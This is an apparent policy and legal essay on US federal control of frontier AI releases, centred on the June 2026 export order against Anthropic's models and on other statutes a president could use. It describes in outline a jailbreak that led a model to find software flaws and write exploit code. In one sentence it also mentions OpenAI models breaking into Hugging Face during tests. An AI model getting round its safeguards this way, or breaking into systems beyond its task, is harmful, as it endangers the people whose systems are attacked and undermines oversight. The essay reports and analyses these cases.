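In August nobody in the government was clearly in charge of this work. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury secretary and the Commerce secretary were leading it jointly, according to a Chinese account of the White House meeting, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

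Trump's announcement did not give the Force any power to approve or stop a model. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that the group would review current law and explore what Congress might do. He expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), the Force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027.

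But the Force's members have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Michael's department buys a great deal of AI. A call from the Force could therefore influence companies even if the Force itself cannot give orders.

Days before the announcement, company leaders including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which sets out four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). The government cannot enforce a moral commitment in court, but an official who wants a company to hold back a model can now remind the company that its leaders signed one.

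### Why a developer agrees

The Center for American Progress sees an implied threat in the order against Anthropic, and the timing fits, since OpenAI accepted limits on its own release two weeks later. But OpenAI had been working with the administration on that release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of an export order cannot explain all of its cooperation. That fear better explains why OpenAI accepted terms it had not expected and openly disliked.

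A threat like this can work even when the developer thinks the government is unlikely to carry it out. Suppose a company cares only about lost days. If it agrees to a request, it loses D days. If it refuses, there is a probability p that the government bans the model for B days, so it loses p × B days on average. The company does better to agree if p is greater than D/B. Altman hoped for a broad release within a couple of weeks, so D was about 14. Anthropic's ban eventually lasted 18 days, and if OpenAI had expected a ban of that length, it should have agreed only if it put the chance above 78%. On 26 June, though, Anthropic's general release was still blocked with no end date. A company that feared a 90-day ban would agree if it put the chance above 16%.

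Surprise controls also lower what investors will pay for a company, because the government might shut off its main product without warning. A short, agreed delay would worry them much less. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) noted that the controls came as the largest AI startups, including Anthropic, were seeking to sell shares to the public.

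The companies also have to deal with the same officials again in a few months. A developer that wins an argument over one model, perhaps because the government's legal position is weak, might find the testers slower with its next one. In June the law firm Skadden was already advising developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for a government access period of up to 30 days (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026)). A company that has built the month into its schedule gives up little by taking part, and a competitor that refuses begins to look suspicious. Repeated dealings also restrain the government, since a developer that is punished after cooperating will hand over less next time. That did not stop Commerce from acting against Anthropic's Fable 5 days after its launch, even though the government had helped to test the model beforehand.

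Government contracts add to the pressure. In May the Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A company that values such work has a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, particularly after the department's long fight with Anthropic. But the government needs the models too. During that fight, in the spring, the White House was developing guidance to let agencies get around the department's designation of Anthropic and use its new models. I think contracts add a little pressure, mostly on companies that already have them, but less than the threat of an export order does.

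### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing", arguing that the president now determines what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. The release of GPT-5.6 supports the claims about early access and timing fairly well. OpenAI wanted to launch the model openly, but officials asked it not to. It first gave access to people officials had approved, then launched broadly once officials were satisfied. This two-week process was much like applying for a licence. The claim about standards is harder to establish, because nobody outside has seen a standard and there may not have been one in June.

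The administration replies that every company chose to take part. The text of the order supports this, as does the opposition to restrictions among some powerful figures close to Trump. Sacks warned in late June that departing from a pro-innovation strategy would put America's lead at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A developer with such allies might be able to refuse a request safely. A case in which a developer refused review, launched a covered model and suffered no consequences would settle the matter. GPT-5.6 was not such a case, and neither was Fable 5, since Anthropic was not refusing a review when Commerce stepped in.

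Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more modestly calls the system "soft compliance", in which companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. That seems about right for the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "Licensing" is too strong a word for the industry as a whole, because open-weight models are reportedly exempt and the order does not cover models with modest hacking ability.

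For the companies it does reach, the informal system is in one way harsher than licensing. If an agency refuses a licence, the applicant can usually demand reasons and ask a court to review them. When OpenAI agreed to a request, it had no decision to appeal.

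## The June 2026 export order and whether export law supports it

Anthropic received a written order, while OpenAI received only a request. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick named the laws he was relying on, and several lawyers who have checked them doubt that they allow the order. Export law mostly concerns sending things to foreigners, but Anthropic's foreign customers were using models that stayed on a server.

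### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble.

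Anthropic's Dario Amodei then had several tense calls with Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, but the officials thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security problem. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic late on Friday afternoon.

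The order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. Export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The term also covers companies incorporated abroad. The requirement therefore applied to a French bank, a Canadian student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers. It also covered Mythos 5, although the reported bypass was of Fable's safeguards and only vetted defenders had access to Mythos.

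Under the order, American citizens could have kept using both models. But a customer's address or payment card doesn't show citizenship, and an American company with one account may employ foreign nationals. Mistakes could bring criminal penalties, so Anthropic shut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, more than 80 people in cybersecurity, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The order made this harder than it needed to be because, as Rozenshtein noted, a ban that includes foreign employees can shut out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

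Lutnick partly relented on 26 June in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the ban, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

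The annex listed exemptions for foreigners, but in practice it determined which American organisations could use the model, which export law does not obviously allow. An American organisation whose staff were all citizens had never needed an exemption, because giving it the model was not an export. Yet Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to what its spokesperson called "the approved set of providers". Anthropic could perhaps have served other all-American teams without breaking the order, but it was very unlikely to try this during the negotiations.

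Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available to the public again on 1 July. In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about significant bypasses, and to set aside computing power for government testing. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reported Lutnick's announcement that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". About a week later, the White House insisted that OpenAI needed no permission to launch GPT-5.6.

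### What each side says happened

The fullest public account from the government's side came from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration reluctantly imposed the control, which it wanted to lift once Anthropic fixed the problem. He added that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks also rejects any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials begged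 the company for hours to work with them.

Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding over a minor finding. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration the company reviewed showed a few simple, already known flaws.

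In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and it did not. The accounts of the timing are also compatible, since several hours of calls could have ended in a 90-minute deadline. It is less clear whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw, as Sacks claims, or refused only to take the model down that afternoon. Anthropic did fix the flaw, but the work took much longer than 90 minutes.

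They disagree more sharply about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, so its view is awkward for him if Anthropic has described it fairly. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. In late July, Rasser still considered it unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

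Officials were reportedly also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, though Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this claim rests on a single source. Anthropic says that the White House never raised the matter with it and that it prohibits use of its products from within China. This dispute may matter more to the legal case than the jailbreak, because Lutnick's stated ground was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of the models. Amazon's finding is evidence about what a user could do with Fable 5, not about who the users were.

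### The powers Lutnick cited

BIS usually controls a product by putting it on a public list, but it can skip that step by sending an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a broader rule. Officials typically have a product and a suspicious buyer in mind, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner in the world.

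Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence end use or end user. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

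The rules define a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or repairing weapons and other listed military items in support of a military intelligence organisation. Breaking into a hospital's computers would not obviously qualify. But the government doesn't need to show such a use if it can show a risk that the model will reach a military-intelligence end user, such as Russia's GRU. That risk is a reasonable concern with Mythos 5, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for it in the models' reported hacking abilities.

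The order covers every foreign person, a far larger group than military-intelligence users such as the GRU. The government could argue that spies hide their identities and that the regulation expressly covers military-intelligence users "wherever located". A ban on Russian addresses alone would be easy to get around, since a Russian officer can open an account through a company in Germany. This argument reasonably supports checking unknown customers abroad, but it is a weak justification for banning Anthropic's own engineers, whose identities the company knew. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country or end use.

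BIS also reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, a consequence Lutnick may not have intended. The presumption makes sense if the customer may be a front for Chinese military intelligence, but applied literally, it would also have covered a Canadian hospital asking to use Fable 5. Lutnick avoided the problem on 26 June by removing the licence requirement for chosen organisations instead of granting them licences.

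Lutnick's other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress wrote section 4817 for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but not yet controlled. The text, as published by FindLaw, requires the president to run an interagency process to identify these technologies. The process must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would keep the technology from spreading abroad. It must also include a public comment period. The commerce secretary may then control a technology "identified pursuant to" this process, including through interim controls such as telling a person that they need a licence.

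So Congress expected letters like Lutnick's to come only after agencies had identified the technology. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had completed that process for Anthropic's models and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce could reply that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for public comment, but the statute's wording is against it. A letter can come before the detailed regulation on a technology and still follow the decision that the technology belongs in the programme. Commerce might do better to argue that it flagged AI in general as an emerging technology long ago, but it would have to explain why a general label was enough to control two particular products.

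Section 4817 also forbids controls on technology described in section 1702(b), a part of the emergency-powers law that protects "informational materials" from government restrictions. Commentators have mostly overlooked this limit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the export regulations lack this protection. That may be true of section 744.22, but an official who relies on section 4817 must respect that protection. One issue in a lawsuit that an Anthropic customer filed on 23 June is whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials.

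Failing to follow the section 4817 process would not by itself invalidate the order, because section 744.22 doesn't depend on that process. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that BIS can apply controls of this sort even to American products that are not on any list. But both provisions apply to exports, re-exports and transfers, so neither supports the order if Anthropic's customers abroad were not receiving an export.

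### Exporting the weights

A developer that copies a model's weights to a server in another country has clearly sent something abroad. A foreign employee in California who works directly with the weights has probably received controlled technology through a deemed export. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights.

But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights. An order covering only the weights would have stopped Anthropic from moving them overseas and kept some of its foreign researchers from doing their jobs, without affecting customers. Even the effect on researchers is uncertain, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code (the instructions that programmers write) but not object code (the form of a program that a computer runs). Most lawyers seem to regard weights as technology. If a court treated them as object code instead, foreign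 researchers could work with them inside the United States without a deemed export.

The Biden administration tried to settle some of this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule capped chip exports by country and added the weights of advanced closed models, but not open-weight models, to the control list as entry 4E091. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as no longer in effect, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, BIS was not enforcing any control-list entry for AI models when it wrote to Anthropic.

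Commerce kept its power over weights after dropping the rule, because an is-informed letter can cover an unlisted item. But dropping the rule makes the June order harder to defend as a normal reading of the law. When officials wrote general rules for AI exports in 2024, they controlled model weights but not the use of hosted models. The next administration rejected even those controls as too burdensome, then imposed a much broader restriction on one company. Dropping the rule also removed a public text that developers could have used in June to check in advance which models were controlled.

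### Exporting the answers

Rozenshtein has suggested that the export might be the model's output. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If someone in Moscow asks Fable 5 how to build a controlled hacking tool and gets working instructions, those instructions may themselves be controlled technology that Anthropic has sent to Russia, even if the model never left the United States. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions to Moscow would have the same problem.

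This theory does not require showing that the model went anywhere. It is fairly convincing for a narrow set of answers, but Lutnick restricted the models, not a class of answers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not specify which controlled items the models' outputs would help anyone build, and Mayer Brown makes a similar complaint. The essay adds that future answers do not exist yet, so a ban on all use restricts potential access to technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

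Most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with weapons, so to justify a total ban over a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic could not filter them out. Rozenshtein acknowledges this, and says the blanket ban would need a preventive justification based on the weakness of the safeguards. That justification would depend on Amazon's report. Anthropic would gain little by arguing that GPT-5.5 gives the same answers, since one company's unlicensed export doesn't excuse another's. A much stronger argument would be that the answers contained no controlled technology, since a few minor flaws that were already known seem unlikely to count as such.

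### Exporting the use of a model

The June order was aimed at the use of AI models, which is where the legal case for it is weakest. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending laws about transfers of sensitive technology to the "mere usage" of AI models.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce has to show a "release" as export law defines it, which requires that the user learn something about the controlled technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. A Fable 5 user types a request and reads a reply, but doesn't see the model's weights, source code or design. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling this a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch".

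For users abroad, Commerce could argue that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country, but BIS had already decided that similar arrangements were not exports. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the export regulations if the provider transfers no controlled software or technology. In 2011 it addressed foreign IT staff who work for a cloud provider. Burns (2013), a talk for university research administrators, summarized its answer as "no problem", because the provider isn't an exporter. In 2014 a company asked BIS about an online store whose customers would use programs in the cloud without downloading them (Bureau of Industry and Security (2014)). According to the export lawyer Thomas DeButts, BIS answered that letting people use controlled software only in the cloud does not export it to them (DeButts (2014)).

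The 2014 opinion comes very close to describing a hosted AI model. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown says companies across the industry had relied on them. The opinions may help explain why Anthropic had no nationality check ready. The company that wrote to BIS in 2009 had asked whether cloud providers must inquire about their users' nationality. If using a cloud service isn't an export, a provider has little reason under export law to build such a check.

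An advisory opinion answers one company's question and is not a regulation, so it doesn't bind the government permanently. Nobody in 2014 was asking about a program that could find a new flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the underlying logic as treating access to an AI capability like access to controlled technical knowledge.

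This makes sense as policy, because a foreign intelligence service that can use Mythos 5 whenever it likes has most of what it would want from owning a copy. It is much weaker as an interpretation of the regulations, because it depends on whether someone gained an ability rather than whether technology was transferred. A foreign army could also gain an ability by hiring an American cloud company to run its calculations, yet BIS decided in 2009 that computing capacity on its own was outside the regulations. In his letter, Lutnick assumed a different rule for AI without mentioning that decision. If the bureau now wants such a rule, it can propose one and explain why.

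### Distillation and published software

Commerce has a better reply based on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a hosted model's answers. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If a competitor can reproduce much of the model from enough answers, the government could argue that selling access amounts to gradually releasing the technology.

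The Harvard Law Review essay answers with the object-code exclusion. The regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it, through a difficult and inefficient process, to something like the original source code. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't count for object code, it is hard to see why it should count for an AI model.

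Commerce could say the comparison understates the threat, since distillation may be much cheaper than reverse engineering and may capture more of what makes the product valuable. The exclusion also covers only deemed exports inside the United States, so a company that ships a controlled program abroad as object code has still exported it. The comparison therefore protects the Canadian student in Boston better than a customer in Toronto, who has to rely on the cloud opinions.

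A concern about distillation also doesn't explain the events of June well. A rival can distil a model from ordinary answers, which no safeguard would block. Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had fixed Amazon's bypass and promised to cooperate on security, even though the fix did nothing to prevent distillation. If distillation had been the main concern, the department would have wanted limits on bulk use or better checks on who was using the model. The single-source report about a China-linked group is the only public sign that officials were thinking about copying.

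Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published software, which gave Anthropic a possible defence. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this "a plausible out". The obvious objection is that Anthropic never published the software, since nobody outside the company and its cloud partners could get a copy. The defence looks hopeless for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

The exemption argument works better for Fable 5 as a reply to the government's own theory. If letting a customer use a model counts as releasing it, then letting the whole public use it looks a lot like publishing it. Commerce would have to argue that access is enough for an export but not for a publication. The exemption also produces a strange result if the June theory is right. Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian use Fable 5, but it might have needed none to post the weights online, where anyone,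 including Russian military intelligence, could download them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to export-controlled technology. It was still pending on the day Commerce lifted the controls, according to Mayer Brown. Rozenshtein reads its passage as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such access, because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

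The House vote is useful but limited evidence. One chamber's vote in 2026 can't establish what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has. The cloud opinions are better evidence because they show how BIS itself understood the law. The bill is consistent with those opinions, since the agency had told companies for 17 years that its rules didn't cover remote use, and the House then voted to cover it. Lutnick acted as though the bill were already in force, but it had not become law.

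The bill would remove the biggest obstacle to the June order, but not every obstacle. Even if it had passed, Commerce would still have had to show that a model, as distinct from its weights, is an item under export law, and that a worldwide ban was a reasonable response to a risk from a few countries' intelligence services. If Commerce relied on section 4817, it would also have had to identify the technology first. Without the bill or something similar, the better reading of export law is that Commerce could restrict the weights and perhaps some dangerous answers, but not all foreign use of a hosted model.

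### The order as a precedent

Commerce withdrew the order a week after the customer sued, before a court could decide whether it was lawful. The order's legal theory therefore remains one department's assertion. The letter bound only Anthropic, and another developer that received a similar one could raise every objection described above.

The practical precedent is stronger. The government showed that it could cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a hosted model in one evening, without a hearing or published reasons, and that the developer would comply before contesting the order. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI over the cloud, particularly makers of security tools, and to foreign staff who help run AI systems. It also sees a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with these models' offensive abilities, but companies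 can't tell which reading BIS holds.

Hoefer expects such one-off decisions to accumulate into an unwritten rule. He distinguishes two standards the government might be applying. It could restrict a model only if that model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other tools offer the same ability. The narrower standard avoids pointless bans but requires officials to know what every rival model can do. The broader one is easier to administer, and its defenders can fairly argue that waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

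Neither standard explains the June order very well. If a dangerous ability were enough, the government should also have sent a letter about GPT-5.5. If the model had to add something new, the order is hard to justify, because Anthropic's tests suggest that the bypass added nothing. Officials may have believed that Amazon's technique would give users access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, which would satisfy either standard, but they have published no evidence that it would.

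Commerce could have started building a proper rule with its existing tools. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a holding category in the control list, where BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and apply them to every developer. That wouldn't settle whether remote use is an export, but companies would at least know what worries the government. Nothing forces the department to do this. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the 2018 act, unlike earlier export control laws, has no expiry date. Commerce can therefore keep using its June reading until a court rejects it or Congress changes the law.

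## Other statutes a president could use

If a court rejects the Commerce Department's June reading of export law, a president who wants to stop a model will need another statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, reviewed eleven groups of existing powers and concluded that even together they could not support a complete licensing system. Holding back one model for a month would require much less authority, and a few of the powers come fairly close to allowing it.

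### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government steer industry toward military needs. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defence several times, and federal guidance now counts cyberattacks among the emergencies that can justify using the Act. A president could therefore invoke it over a model's hacking ability even in peacetime.

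Biden used one of the milder powers in the Defense Production Act. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president demand information to administer the Act or to study the country's industrial base. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they secured model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that the Act was about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI thought this argument was weak but noted that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, so indefinite reporting was unusual. Trump cancelled the order before any court ruled on it.

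Another president could make the same demands. *Public participation in rulemaking*, a section of the U.S. Code, exempts regulations under the Act from the ordinary rulemaking procedures, although the public normally gets 30 days to comment. Anyone who wilfully refused to answer would risk a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. But section 705 only lets the government collect information, so a developer could report an alarming test result and still release the model the next day.

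Title I of the Act is much stronger. Section 101 (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code) lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate for national defence. The government regularly uses the priority power in defence purchasing. It used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has rarely used that power since.

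In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to obtain a model from Anthropic, rather than to stop a release. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon gave it until that Friday to accept the military's terms, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two demands the Pentagon might make. It could demand the existing model without those contractual limits, which the Act's broadly worded allocation power arguably permits. It could also order Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, but that looks more like ordering a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. A president who ordered a developer to retrain a model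 with stronger safeguards before launch would have the same difficulty.

To block a launch outright, the president would have to treat access to the model as a service and allocate all of it to approved users. Section 101(a) is broad enough to support this reading, but section 101(b) forbids the president to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding both that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. A hosted model isn't scarce in this sense, because the NSA can use Mythos 5 without taking it away from a bank, as long as there are enough chips for both. The president would be worried that too many people could get the model, not that there was a shortage.

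Government lawyers could argue that the scarcity test doesn't apply to a hosted model, because Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991 but left section 101(b) referring only to "material". A judge might still doubt that Congress meant to give presidents more power over software than over steel. An Energy Department regulation reproduced by FindLaw is also unhelpful to the government. Under it, federal policy is to use allocation only when supply is insufficient or when priority orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption, and never for retail rationing.

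Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but the Institute for Law & AI finds no use of the allocation power since the Cold War. Rozenshtein seems to be right at least about Trump, because in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. This is only a partial precedent for restricting AI models, because the masks and gloves were in short supply.

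A president could also delay a launch indirectly. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could order a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, or allocate chips only to developers that met the government's conditions. A large enough priority order for computing time might leave a developer unable to serve a new model to the public. The institute considered such uses unlikely and more aggressive than any before them, but it was writing well before the June order, which would also have seemed unlikely at the time.

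Section 708 has attracted less attention and may be more useful. Rival developers that agree to delay their models could face an antitrust suit. Section 708 gives them a legal defence if the president approves the agreement as helping national defence. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could cover an agreement to pause or pace the growth of training runs. The president couldn't force anyone to sign, but companies whose leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities might welcome the protection if they decided to hold back models together.

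Most of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not award new priority-rated contracts during the gap. Congress has since renewed the Act for a few months at a time. The latest extension is part of a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). If Title I lapses again, section 705 will, by its own wording, last another two years. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists section 708 among the few provisions with no expiry date.

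A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. According to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president could meet that condition by declaring a national emergency.

### The emergency-powers act

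The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest.

For users abroad, the act avoids the main problem with the June order, which was that Commerce had to show that using a hosted model was an export. Under sanctions law, the government needs only a transaction, and selling a subscription to someone in Moscow is plainly one. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services.

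The act is much less useful within the United States. When a hospital in Ohio buys access to a model from a company in California, neither is foreign. Officials might point to the developer's foreign shareholders, but that argument would let the president halt the sales of almost any large American company. The threat also has to come from abroad. Chinese spies using an American model would qualify, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face would be hard to count as a foreign threat, because that danger began in an American company's own tests. Judges may also be wary of new uses of the act after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in early 2026.

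The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the president from using the act to block the import or export of informational materials, such as books, films and artworks, in any format. It makes an exception for material that export law controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the amendment when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

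No court has decided whether the amendment protects an AI model. The Treasury limits the exemption to material that already exists. A model's answers don't exist until a customer asks for them, so the Treasury could describe them as a made-to-order service. Model weights already exist, and a court might treat a published set of them as information in a new format, but it might equally treat them as a working machine made of numbers. If a court took the first view, open-weight models would have firmer legal protection than hosted ones.

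A Harvard Law Review essay argues that the emergency-powers act is an even weaker basis for the June order than export law, partly because the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. That seems a small obstacle, since a president can sign an executive order just as quickly. The Berman Amendment is a more serious obstacle. But the June order covered every foreigner in the world, and a sanction limited to Russia or to named hacking groups would be considerably easier to defend.

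### Supply-chain rules for foreign technology

In 2019 Trump used the emergency-powers act to issue Executive Order 13873, on information and communications technology. The rules that followed let the Commerce Department block dealings in technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the dealings pose an unacceptable risk. In 2024 the department used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The rules are separate from the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

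Commerce could use these rules to keep a product off the American market, but only if it came from an adversary. It could try to stop Moonshot AI from selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, but that would not affect copies Americans had already downloaded. Moonshot could also invoke the Berman Amendment, because the rules draw their authority from the emergency-powers act.

The rules are close to useless against an American developer. Harvard Law Review points out that the 2019 order targets imports, not exports, and has agencies determine whether particular countries or people are foreign adversaries. That category does not include Anthropic or a Canadian student in Boston.

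### Secrecy by law

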